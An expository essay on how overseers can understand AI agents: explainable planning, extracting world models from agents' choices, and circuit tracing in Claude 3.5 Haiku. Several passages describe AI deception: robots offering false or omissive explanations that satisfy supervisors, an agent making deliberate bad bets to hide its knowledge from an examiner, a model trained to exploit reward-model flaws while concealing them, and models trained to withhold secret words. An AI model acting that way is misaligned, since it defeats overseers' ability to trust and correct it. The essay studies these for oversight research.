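The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Suppose the rescue robot could clear the rubble from the 6-step route, which would raise that route's cost to 15. If α and β are 1 and each correction costs c, taking the 10-step route and explaining it costs 10 + 2c, ignoring any remaining surprise. The robot should therefore take the 10-step route and explain it if c is below 2.5. If the radio link is poor or the supervisor is very busy, c may be above 2.5, and the robot should clear the rubble.

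In the study with 27 participants, the plans and explanations had these averages:

| Type of plan | Corrections to explain it | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the supervisor | None | 16 |

The ratios are only a rough guide because not every map offered all three types, but they suggest that meeting the supervisor's expectations can take a lot of effort.

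Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to people's difficulty in working out the best plan. The second reason is a problem for the method, which assumes that anyone with the right model can see which plan is best. In a large building, a supervisor could have a perfect map and still not see why the robot's route was the shortest.

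Another drawback of explicable plans is that they leave an overseer's mistaken beliefs in place. If the robot cleared the rubble and explained nothing, the supervisor would still think the door on the 8-step route was open and might send a rescuer that way.

### Estimating what the supervisor believes

The robot needs some version of M_H, the model in the supervisor's head. The 2017 paper assumed that the robot had it, in the same format as its own model. Sreedharan and colleagues describe ways to manage with less. If the robot is unsure about a few points, it can look for one explanation that works whatever the supervisor believes about them. In one of their examples, four uncertain points give 16 possible models. The program avoids checking all of them by using two extremes. The permissive model includes every possibility that would make the task easier, and the strict model includes every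 possible obstacle. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model and still works in the strict one, it is optimal in all 16, because none of them allows a better plan than the permissive model does.

An explanation that covers every case may include facts that the supervisor already knows, so sometimes the robot should ask first. In another example, the robot asks whether the supervisor knows that a path has collapsed. The supervisor says yes, and the robot has nothing left to explain.

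A robot can also infer beliefs from behaviour. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a cooking game in which a person and a robot make salads together. The robot keeps estimating which plan the person is following and offers an explanation when that plan probably differs from its own, for example when the person reaches for more lettuce but the robot's plan requires a plate. In a user study, the explanations significantly improved the team's performance and people's opinion of the robot. However, each explanation included what the person should do next, so participants may have benefited more from the instructions than from understanding the robot, as in the StarCraft team's building task. Gao and colleagues also assume that the robot's knowledge of the task is correct. If the person ignores an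 explanation, the robot replans around what they did, but the person has no way to tell it that it is wrong.

Even if the robot knew M_H exactly, it would still have to choose an explanation, because a plan can have several minimal ones. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some of these more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

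### When the robot is the one that is wrong

A supervisor also has to be able to correct the robot. Model reconciliation could make this easier, because it gives the supervisor specific statements to dispute. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant for people such as fire commanders. In one example, it proposes a plan with unexpected steps for alerting fire chiefs. The commander asks why, and RADAR shows two rules from its model. The first requires alerting the chief before deploying rescuers, and the second requires the same before deploying large engines. The commander accepts the first rule and rejects the second. RADAR then corrects its model and produces a new plan.

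Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, formalizes reconciliation that includes such corrections by the user. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose using a language model to work out from conversation which facts the person or the robot is missing. This is a step towards models that people and agents edit jointly, and it doesn't assume that either side starts with a complete model. Their proposed experiment, about hosting a dinner party, would give both sides true but incomplete information, so it wouldn't test what happens when one of them is wrong.

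Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, have built a system of this kind for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. It needs no explicit version of M_H, because the user's question reveals the relevant part. Suppose the user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model picks out the action and the object, then checks the robot's records in a fixed order:

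1. Is this a kind of object that the robot can recognise?
2. Is the action in fact possible already?
3. Has the robot located such an object nearby?
4. Is a precondition of the action missing?

The answers determine the explanation, and the user can reply to it. If the robot won't open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the program will overwrite that entry.

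The researchers tested the explanations in simulation, running each situation three times. Every explanation was correct in the 13 situations where the robot had failed to locate an object, and 78.8% were correct in the 11 where a precondition was missing. Many of the errors came from unusual names, such as "bagganas", the IKEA product name under which the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet. The language model sometimes mistook it for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy to 92.4%. The same model did considerably worse when it had the camera image but not the robot's records, so the explanations depended on the records and not just on the model's common sense.

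This design adds a new source of error. The robot's model is explicit and determines which actions it offers, but the user sees only the language model's account of it, which may be wrong. The user may also be wrong, and if they insist that an object is there, the program will eventually add it to the robot's model, even if the language model can't find it in the camera image. The researchers haven't yet run a user study, so it isn't clear how often people would notice either kind of mistake.

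### False explanations that satisfy

The method requires every correction to match the robot's own model. Without that rule, the same search could produce lies. Suppose the two shorter routes begin in the same corridor. The robot could falsely report that this corridor has collapsed, and that one correction would make the 10-step route look as good as the two honest ones do. Chakraborti and colleagues recognised this possibility in 2017. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

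*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) surveyed 147 people about such lies. Participants imagined a search after an earthquake in which one teammate is puzzled by the other's roundabout route. The true explanation involves several piles of rubble, but falsely claiming that a certain door is blocked would be quicker. The first group considered a human lying to a human, the second a robot lying to a human, and the third a human lying to a robot. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, especially in the third group, where about 60% were positive. When participants were told that the teammate would find out, only the third group remained positive.

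The researchers also asked about an explanation that was true but had played no part in the planning, namely that the left and right sides of the upper map don't connect. This was more popular. When both teammates were human, over half approved and only 15% objected, and support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation. Such an explanation may be adequate for a teammate who needs to know about the building, but it is unfaithful as an account of how the robot plans, which is what an overseer wants to know.

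A robot can exploit a supervisor's false belief even when its explanation is strictly true and faithful. Suppose the supervisor wrongly thinks that a fire has closed the 8-step route. The robot then needs to mention only the rubble for the supervisor to accept the plan, and the supervisor remains wrong about the fire. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call this lying by omission.

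They also observe that lies are harder to compute, because a program that may change anything in the supervisor's model must search more possibilities than one limited to the truth. This offers little protection, because a designer can restrict the search to a few convenient kinds of lie. A better safeguard would be a separate tool with access to M_R that checks each correction before the supervisor sees it. The supervisor can't check the corrections alone, because a good lie makes the plan look right just as the truth would. A similar problem arises when developers reward agents for answers that an evaluator accepts.

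### Agents without a planning model

Model reconciliation requires a model with named facts and actions that the supervisor understands. Agents that learn from experience rarely have one. For these agents, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a symbolic model afterwards, in the user's vocabulary, that approximates the task around the decision in question. They illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

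The supervisor would again have readable facts and rules to question, but the agent would no longer use them to make decisions. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that one could call these explanations lies too, because the agent never explicitly used the model they convey. People have to find out whether a learned agent has a model before they can reconcile it with a supervisor's.

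## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The StarCraft agent learned to play without a written model of the game, but it may have learned its own model, spread through the numbers in its network. Some researchers have doubted that capable agents need a model at all. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting directly to the world, which is its own best model. People who disagreed often cited the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which supposedly proved that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But a controller that takes the same action in every situation can satisfy that theorem.

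Two newer theorems, both from Google DeepMind, give better reasons to expect an agent to have a world model. Each shows that an agent must have learned one if it is competent across a wide enough range of situations. Each also comes with a procedure for working out the model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

### Finding where a choice switches

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its surroundings change. Their agent makes a single decision, which affects its reward but not its surroundings. The surroundings change through an intervention, or through a mixture in which chance determines which of several interventions occurs. The agent knows the odds in each mixture but not which intervention occurs. They prove that, in almost all such problems, if an agent chooses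 optimally under every mixture, its choices reveal the full causal model of whatever affects its reward, including the arrows and the probabilities.

Suppose an agent decides each morning whether a hospital should call in extra nurses. It scores 1 point for calling them on a busy day or leaving them at home on a quiet one, and 0 otherwise. It can't see beforehand whether flu is spreading or how busy the ward will be, so it should call the nurses whenever the chance of a busy day is above one half.

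An examiner who knows the scoring wants to find out what the agent knows about flu. In a simulation, the examiner causes a flu outbreak with probability q and otherwise makes the ward quiet. If q is 0, the agent leaves the nurses at home. As q rises, the agent at some point starts calling them, say at q = 0.625. There the two choices must be equally good:

0.625 × P(busy | do(flu)) = 0.5
P(busy | do(flu)) = 0.8

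Next, the examiner prevents flu with probability q and otherwise makes the ward busy. If the agent now switches its decision about nurses at q = 0.556, then P(quiet | do(no flu)) is 0.5/0.556, or 0.9, and the chance of a busy day without flu is only 0.1. So flu affects how busy the ward is. With a third mixture that lets flu occur naturally, the examiner could find how often the ward is busy on ordinary days and use that to calculate how common flu is.

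Real agents aren't optimal. If an agent earns slightly less reward than it could, the recovered model is slightly wrong, with an error roughly proportional to the lost reward, and the examiner may miss arrows that represent weak effects. Richens and Everitt recovered models in this way from simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

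They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system would need the same knowledge to do this. The pneumonia networks' accuracy was not evidence of such knowledge, because they were tested on patients receiving the usual care.

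The theorem covers only the causes of the agent's reward, which is an important limit for an overseer. If nurses' exhaustion doesn't affect the reward, the agent can choose optimally without knowing anything about it. The examiner must also know the reward exactly and be able to intervene on every relevant variable. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its surroundings, so it doesn't cover most robots or game-playing agents, although Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended to them.

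### Agents that pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem does cover agents that change their surroundings. Instead of changing the world, the examiner changes the agent's goal.

The world has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current one. When it takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability, P_ss′(a). A world model is a table of estimates of these probabilities. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two actions and that it can get from any state to any other. The second assumption excludes permanent damage, a serious omission for anyone worried about accidents.

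A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A simple goal is to take some action now, or to reach some state at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, called sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

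The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition sets a minimum success rate and doesn't require the agent to reason in any particular way. The StarCraft agent learned to pursue only one goal, so it is not goal-conditioned, and the theorem doesn't show whether it has a world model.

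### Betting on a stiff door

Suppose a rescue robot sometimes has to push a stiff door that swings shut behind it. The door opens on 30% of pushes, and an examiner wants to know whether the robot has learned this. The examiner gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Step left now, then push the door 20 times and have it open at most k times.
- Step right now, then push the door 20 times and have it open more than k times.

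The robot must push the door 20 times either way, so its first step depends on how often it expects the door to open. The examiner starts with a low k and raises it until the robot switches from right to left.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.8% | 76.2% | Right |
| 5 | 41.6% | 58.4% | Right |
| 6 | 60.8% | 39.2% | Left |

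An optimal robot switches at k = 6. The algorithm subtracts one half from 6 and divides by the number of pushes, 20, to get an estimate of 27.5%.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would also have to switch at k = 6. Stepping left at k = 5 would give it a 41.6% chance of success, only 71% of the 58.4% it would get from the best choice. A failure rate of 0.3 would permit that mistake, and the estimate might then be 22.5%.

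The examiner can stop the test after seeing the robot's first step. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state fills in the whole table. The same algorithm works for any agent and world that meet the assumptions, however the agent was built.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Write P for a true probability and P̂ for the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

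|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With δ = 0.1, the largest possible errors are approximately as follows:

| True probability | Depth n = 50 | Depth n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

Increasing the depth tenfold reduces the maximum error by a factor of about three. Even an agent that performs very badly must have learned an accurate model if it does no worse on long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, for instance, the same accuracy requires about nine times the depth.

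The bottom row is less reassuring, because the error at depth 50 can be twice the probability of a 1% event. Suppose the robot loses radio contact on 1% of its trips through a certain corridor. Each trip uses two sub-goals, so a goal of depth 50 allows only 24 trips, and the robot will most likely keep contact on all of them. Optimal robots that put the risk at 0, 1% or 2% would always place the same bets. The bound guarantees an error of no more than a tenth of the true probability only at depths of about 22,000 or more.

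This weakness lies partly in the agent itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn rare transitions at all. An overseer may care most about rare events, such as accidents, but the agent's competence is little evidence that it knows about them.

### Experiments in a small world

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these agents.

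| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The bound guaranteed nothing about these agents because each one failed completely at some goals. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models from the more experienced agents. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned, not from the extraction.

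The test agents, however, were model-based. Each built its own table of probabilities from its exploration and used it to plan. The algorithm saw only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model that is already there. It doesn't test the more surprising claim, that an agent trained without a model has one too, for which the evidence is the proof.

### Agents that need no model

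An agent may not need a model if it pursues only immediate goals. Suppose a robot's goal is to have a door open at the next step, and it can either push or kick the door. It needs to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely. It would push whether the success rates for pushing and kicking were 30% and 20% or 90% and 5%.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent is optimal only at goals for the next step, its choices don't rule out any value for any of the probabilities. This is because all its actions might be equally good, in which case any choice would be optimal. A recommender that picked each post only to get the next click could therefore do its job perfectly without a model of how posts change people's opinions.

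### What kind of causal knowledge

The recovered table gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action, so it describes the effects of interventions, but only those the agent can make. Suppose each state of the hospital records whether flu is spreading and whether the ward is busy. The table could show that the two tend to occur together without showing which causes the other, so it might not reveal what a vaccination campaign would do. The 2024 theorem does recover such causal links. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

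Counterfactuals are even harder to recover. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even a perfect table does not in general determine them. If the robot pushed the door and it stayed shut, the table gives the chance that a kick would open a door like that, but not whether a kick would have worked on that occasion. The same gap appeared in the example of the pneumonia patient who survived intensive care.

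### Agents that act at random

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, an agent could settle every bet by tossing a coin and still do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

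Nayebi also allows random choices, and requires the agent to do well only on average across the bets, not on every one. This works because a wrong bet reduces the agent's success more when the odds are lopsided. If one side wins 80% of the time, an agent that bets on the other side one time in ten wins 7.5% less often than it could. With odds of 51 to 49, it could bet on the wrong side every time and win only about 4% less often. Good average results therefore show that the agent gets the clear cases right, and the examiner can use those cases to estimate the probability.

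Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The examiner can ask the robot to choose between the door opening several times in a row and staying shut several times in a row. If the door has a 30% chance of opening, an optimal robot would rather bet on it opening once than on it staying shut four times in a row (a 24% chance), but would rather bet on it staying shut three times in a row (34%) than on it opening once. These two answers place the probability between about 28% and 32%. With goals like these, the error also shrinks faster than the original bound guarantees as the goals get longer.

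### Agents that can't see everything

Few real agents can observe the complete state of the world. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for agents with partial information, but the result is weaker than it sounds. The examiner must state the goals in terms of the true state, even if the agent can't perceive it, so an agent might achieve a goal without realising it. The test goals also have no time limit, so after the first step, wandering at random works as well as any other strategy. The agent therefore has to know the probability it is betting on, but not how to find its way around.

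If the goals instead concern what the agent observes, the result does not always hold. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, it could achieve all such goals without knowing anything about the underlying environment.

Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion. Different hidden worlds can look identical to an agent, so good performance alone doesn't reveal which one the agent is in, but it does show that the agent has a certain kind of memory. For example, if two corridors look the same but only one leads to an exit, a robot that reliably predicts where it will end up must keep track of how it reached the corridor. An overseer could conclude that the robot distinguishes the two situations, but couldn't tell what the robot thinks the difference is.

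### Where the agent performs badly

The bound applies to an agent whose failure rate stays below δ for every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is suboptimal and its choices depend only on its goal and the current state, no δ below 1 holds at every depth. Because small errors compound, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one task will do less than 10% as well as possible on 230 repetitions of it. To keep δ at 0.1 over 500 equally difficult sub-goals, an agent could lose only about 0.02% on each.

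This doesn't refute the 2025 theorem, whose proof requires competence only on a small set of test goals. But it means the guarantee can't cover everything an imperfect agent might do, and an examiner has to find out where the agent is competent.

Lu and colleagues also show why we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has a false model of the world or plans badly. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, we can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would be good. Suppose the robot ignores a short, clear corridor and takes a long detour. It may believe that rubble blocks the corridor, in which case the detour makes sense, or it may know that the corridor is clear and have planned badly.

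One proposal is therefore to certify individual transitions. For each one, the examiner gives the agent a series of bets and works out the range of probabilities that would justify its choices. If the true probability lies in that range, the transition passes. The maximum error for certified transitions is usually lower than before. With δ = 0.1 and n = 50, it is about 0.043 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, it is about 0.013, which is still larger than the probability itself.

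In a test of this method, an agent trained in a maze of 625 cells reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they were at certified transitions. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. But to certify a transition, the examiner needs its true probability or a good estimate of it. The method can therefore audit an agent's knowledge of environments that people already understand, such as a simulator, but not environments where the agent knows more than they do.

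### A model that the overseer can't edit

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or how the agent represents it. For example, an agent could consist of an enormous list of goals and situations, with the right action beside each. An examiner could recover the door's 30% chance of opening from this list, although no entry stands for that probability.

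Suppose the recovered table shows that the robot expects the door to open 60% of the time. The overseer has learned something useful from the robot's own choices, which the hand-drawn StarCraft graph could not offer. But if the 60% is a mistake, changing it to 30% in the table would not change the robot. The overseer would have to retrain the robot or find the belief inside its network and change it there.

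The theorem concerns the true probabilities, which a competent agent must have learned, but an overseer is often looking for a false belief, like the one about asthma. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm can recover an agent's own beliefs, true or false, if the agent has a world model and acts almost optimally according to it. An overseer who relies on this version has to assume that the agent has a world model. The algorithm may also underestimate the knowledge of an agent that plans poorly.

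The agent must also be trying to achieve the goals it receives. An agent that deliberately made some bad bets could misrepresent what it knows. The algorithm would not detect this, because it stops at the first switch and never checks whether later answers are consistent with it.

Even with an honest and competent agent, the overseer would have a great deal to read. The table for the 625-cell maze, with five actions, has almost 2 million entries. If each of the nine variables in the StarCraft graph could take just ten values, the game would have a billion states. The examiner also has to list the states before starting, so the table can't show a distinction that the agent makes but the examiner hasn't thought of. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable algorithms to future work.

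### Separating beliefs from goals

Both theorems assume that the examiner knows what the agent is trying to achieve. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that puts a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the destination. Someone who saw only the delivery couldn't tell whether the drone had a bad map or a bad goal.

More observations may not separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose a robot will use up to 2 units of battery to search a room. If it cares only about the expected benefit, that limit equals the chance it assigns to finding a survivor multiplied by the value it places on finding one. The robot may believe the chance is 20% and value a survivor at 10 units, or believe it is 50% and value a survivor at 4. Watching it search the same room again would not show which is true. The either-or goals avoid this problem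 because both branches count equally as success, so only the probabilities can affect the choice.

Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method finds the world model from a policy and a goal.

Recovering both the model and the goal from behaviour requires further assumptions. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that an agent's preferences determine its beliefs and values if those preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, but most current AI systems don't satisfy these axioms. Even when a set of beliefs and values fits an agent's behaviour, it may not reflect anything the agent has learned, since one can also assign beliefs and values to an agent that acts at random. An overseer who is unsure of both the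 agent's goals and its beliefs therefore needs other evidence, such as the activity inside its network.

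## Tracing the causal steps inside a language model

Anyone who runs a neural network can record every number it computes, change some of those numbers partway through, and see how the output changes. This makes a network easy to experiment on, but the results are hard to interpret because the numbers have no labels and a large language model produces billions of them.

Two papers from the AI company Anthropic describe a way to turn some of this activity into a causal graph, called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. The graph's variables are steps in the network's own computation rather than things in the world. An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" means that the network's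 activity for Dallas raises its activity for Texas.

### Building the graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one new token at a time. Each token has its own list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. They alternate with layers of artificial neurons, which process each list separately. Ameisen and colleagues consider these neurons hard to interpret individually, because many respond to several unrelated things. They therefore build the graph in four steps.

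1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron layers using "features", which are meant to be easier to interpret. The training penalises both errors and the use of many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active for any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.
2. They put the features in place of the neurons to make a "replacement model". This is an imperfect copy. In a test on a smaller language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction for whatever the features miss, and they copy the original's attention patterns. The output for that prompt then matches exactly.
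3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They prune the graph, removing whatever has little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%.

The third step is simple arithmetic once the attention patterns are fixed. Write a_s for the activity of feature s and w_st for the strength of its connection to feature t. Then

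contribution of s to t = a_s × w_st
total input to t = sum of all the contributions

Suppose "Dallas" has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 1.5 to "Texas", while "state" has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5. They contribute 6 and 1, so "Texas" receives 7. Without "Dallas" it would receive only 1, which might be too little to activate it. In a real graph, some of the input also comes from the corrections, which nobody can interpret.

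Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers explore it on screen and group related features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

The replacement model gives the same answer as the original for this prompt, but may reach it in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original network.

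### From Dallas to Austin

When the researchers gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The main paths in the graph were:

Dallas → Texas
capital → say a capital
Texas + say a capital → say Austin

There was also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku apparently used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

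To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers ran a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California", Haiku answered "Sacramento".

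These are interventions in the sense of do(X = x). The researchers chose their groups and labels before measuring the effects, so the predictions could have failed. Some of the agreement was guaranteed, because the procedure holds activity in the earlier layers at set values and any effects there must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the final answer, which were not guaranteed to match. Changing "Texas" inside Haiku changed what it wrote, whereas redrawing the StarCraft agent's graph could never have changed that agent's moves.

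### When a simple model is a true summary

"City → state → capital" is a causal model with three variables. The theory of causal abstraction defines what it would take for such a small model to be true of a huge network. It requires a translation between the two, which identifies the part of the network that carries each variable and the pattern of activity that stands for each value. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions have matching effects in both:

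translation of [network after do(part for X = pattern for x)] = small model after do(X = x)

Researchers can't try every intervention, so they usually sample them by swapping internal states between inputs. This is an interchange intervention. With the prompts about Dallas and Oakland, it would work as follows:

1. Run the network on the Oakland prompt and record the activity in the part that supposedly carries the state.
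2. Run it on the Dallas prompt, but overwrite that part with the recorded activity.
3. Compare the network's answer with the small model's. The small model now has "California" as the state, so it predicts "Sacramento".

If the network had merely memorised a capital for each city and that part played no role, it would still answer "Austin". The test's score is the share of swaps, across many pairs of prompts, for which the small model predicts the right answer.

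Pairs of cities in the same state can inflate the score. Dallas and Houston are both in Texas, so the small model predicts "Austin" with or without the swap. If 40 of 100 pairs were like this, a network unaffected by the swaps would still score 40%. Researchers also have to show that the part carries the state and not the finished answer. They could swap in activity recorded from a prompt asking for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. The Dallas prompt should then produce "Sacramento" if the part carries only the state, or "Los Angeles" if it carries the answer.

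The translation also has to be fairly simple. A sufficiently complicated one could compute the geography itself, and the small model would then match a network that contained no information about states.

The swap of Texas for California was a looser version of this test, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying a recorded state. They sometimes had to activate the features more strongly when the replacement for Texas wasn't a US state. In another experiment, they made Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite by setting the synonym features to six times their natural activity. The answer changed only when the activity reached about four times its natural level. This shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at their usual strength. Haiku also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin,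 so a more accurate small model would add a third arrow to the three-variable chain, directly from city to capital.

### A sum done one way and explained another

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. An approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. An exact path handles only the last digits, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Haiku answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

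Haiku also used the memorised fact in places that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation where it predicted the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 + 9" with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

They then asked Haiku how it had done the sum. It said it had used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before.

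Nothing suggests that Haiku was hiding its method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, while the two paths it uses to add emerged because they produced correct answers. Its account therefore reads like a sincere report, in the first person and with correct arithmetic, but misdescribes the process. An overseer who looked only for signs of deception could easily miss the error.

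An overseer who believed the account would also expect the wrong mistakes. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59, but will still get 42 + 37 right, because there is nothing to carry. If Haiku used only the two paths, a poor estimate could make it answer 69 or 89 to 42 + 37.

### A goal that the researchers had planted

Attribution graphs can also show how a goal influences a language model's output. Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The language model was trained on documents describing these flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to exploit even flaws it had not been directly trained to exploit, and its training penalised it for mentioning the flaws.

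The researchers found a feature that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared outside a conversation. After a question about law schools, the model almost always added advice either to call the police if the user saw a crime (42% of samples) or to vote (56%). Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

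When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, however, the features for the flaws contributed only weakly, and most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features. Training had apparently created a habit as well as a goal. An overseer who watched only the model's behaviour could not easily have told the habit from the goal, just as one watching the delivery drone could not easily have told whether it had a bad map or a bad goal.

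This was a favourable case because the researchers knew the goal before they started looking and had trained their features on text that included the documents describing the flaws. A goal that nobody suspects is harder to find.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of what the network was doing.

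Attention is the largest gap in the original method. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. For example, they gave a model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N. The model correctly added "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by directing attention to the other words. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

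The labels can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that researchers found a feature that seemed to represent God, and later learned that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to seemingly unrelated text. Teams that mapped the same network also reported different features. A diagram with three named boxes can therefore look more certain than it is.

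When Anthropic announced the method, it estimated that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that generates graphs for several publicly available models, but someone still has to interpret them. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

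### Asking about internal activity in words

A quicker approach is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert recorded activity from one model into a prompt for a second, the "oracle", along with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. They trained it on about a million examples. Using only the recorded activity, it had to answer questions about the model's instructions, classify text, or predict the words before or after a passage.

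They then tested the oracle on models trained to withhold information. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. In another, models followed coded instructions that they had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Training one of the smaller oracles took 10 hours on one advanced chip, and asking it a question takes no special skill. But an overseer who relied on it to find the secret words would have got a wrong answer or none about four times in five.

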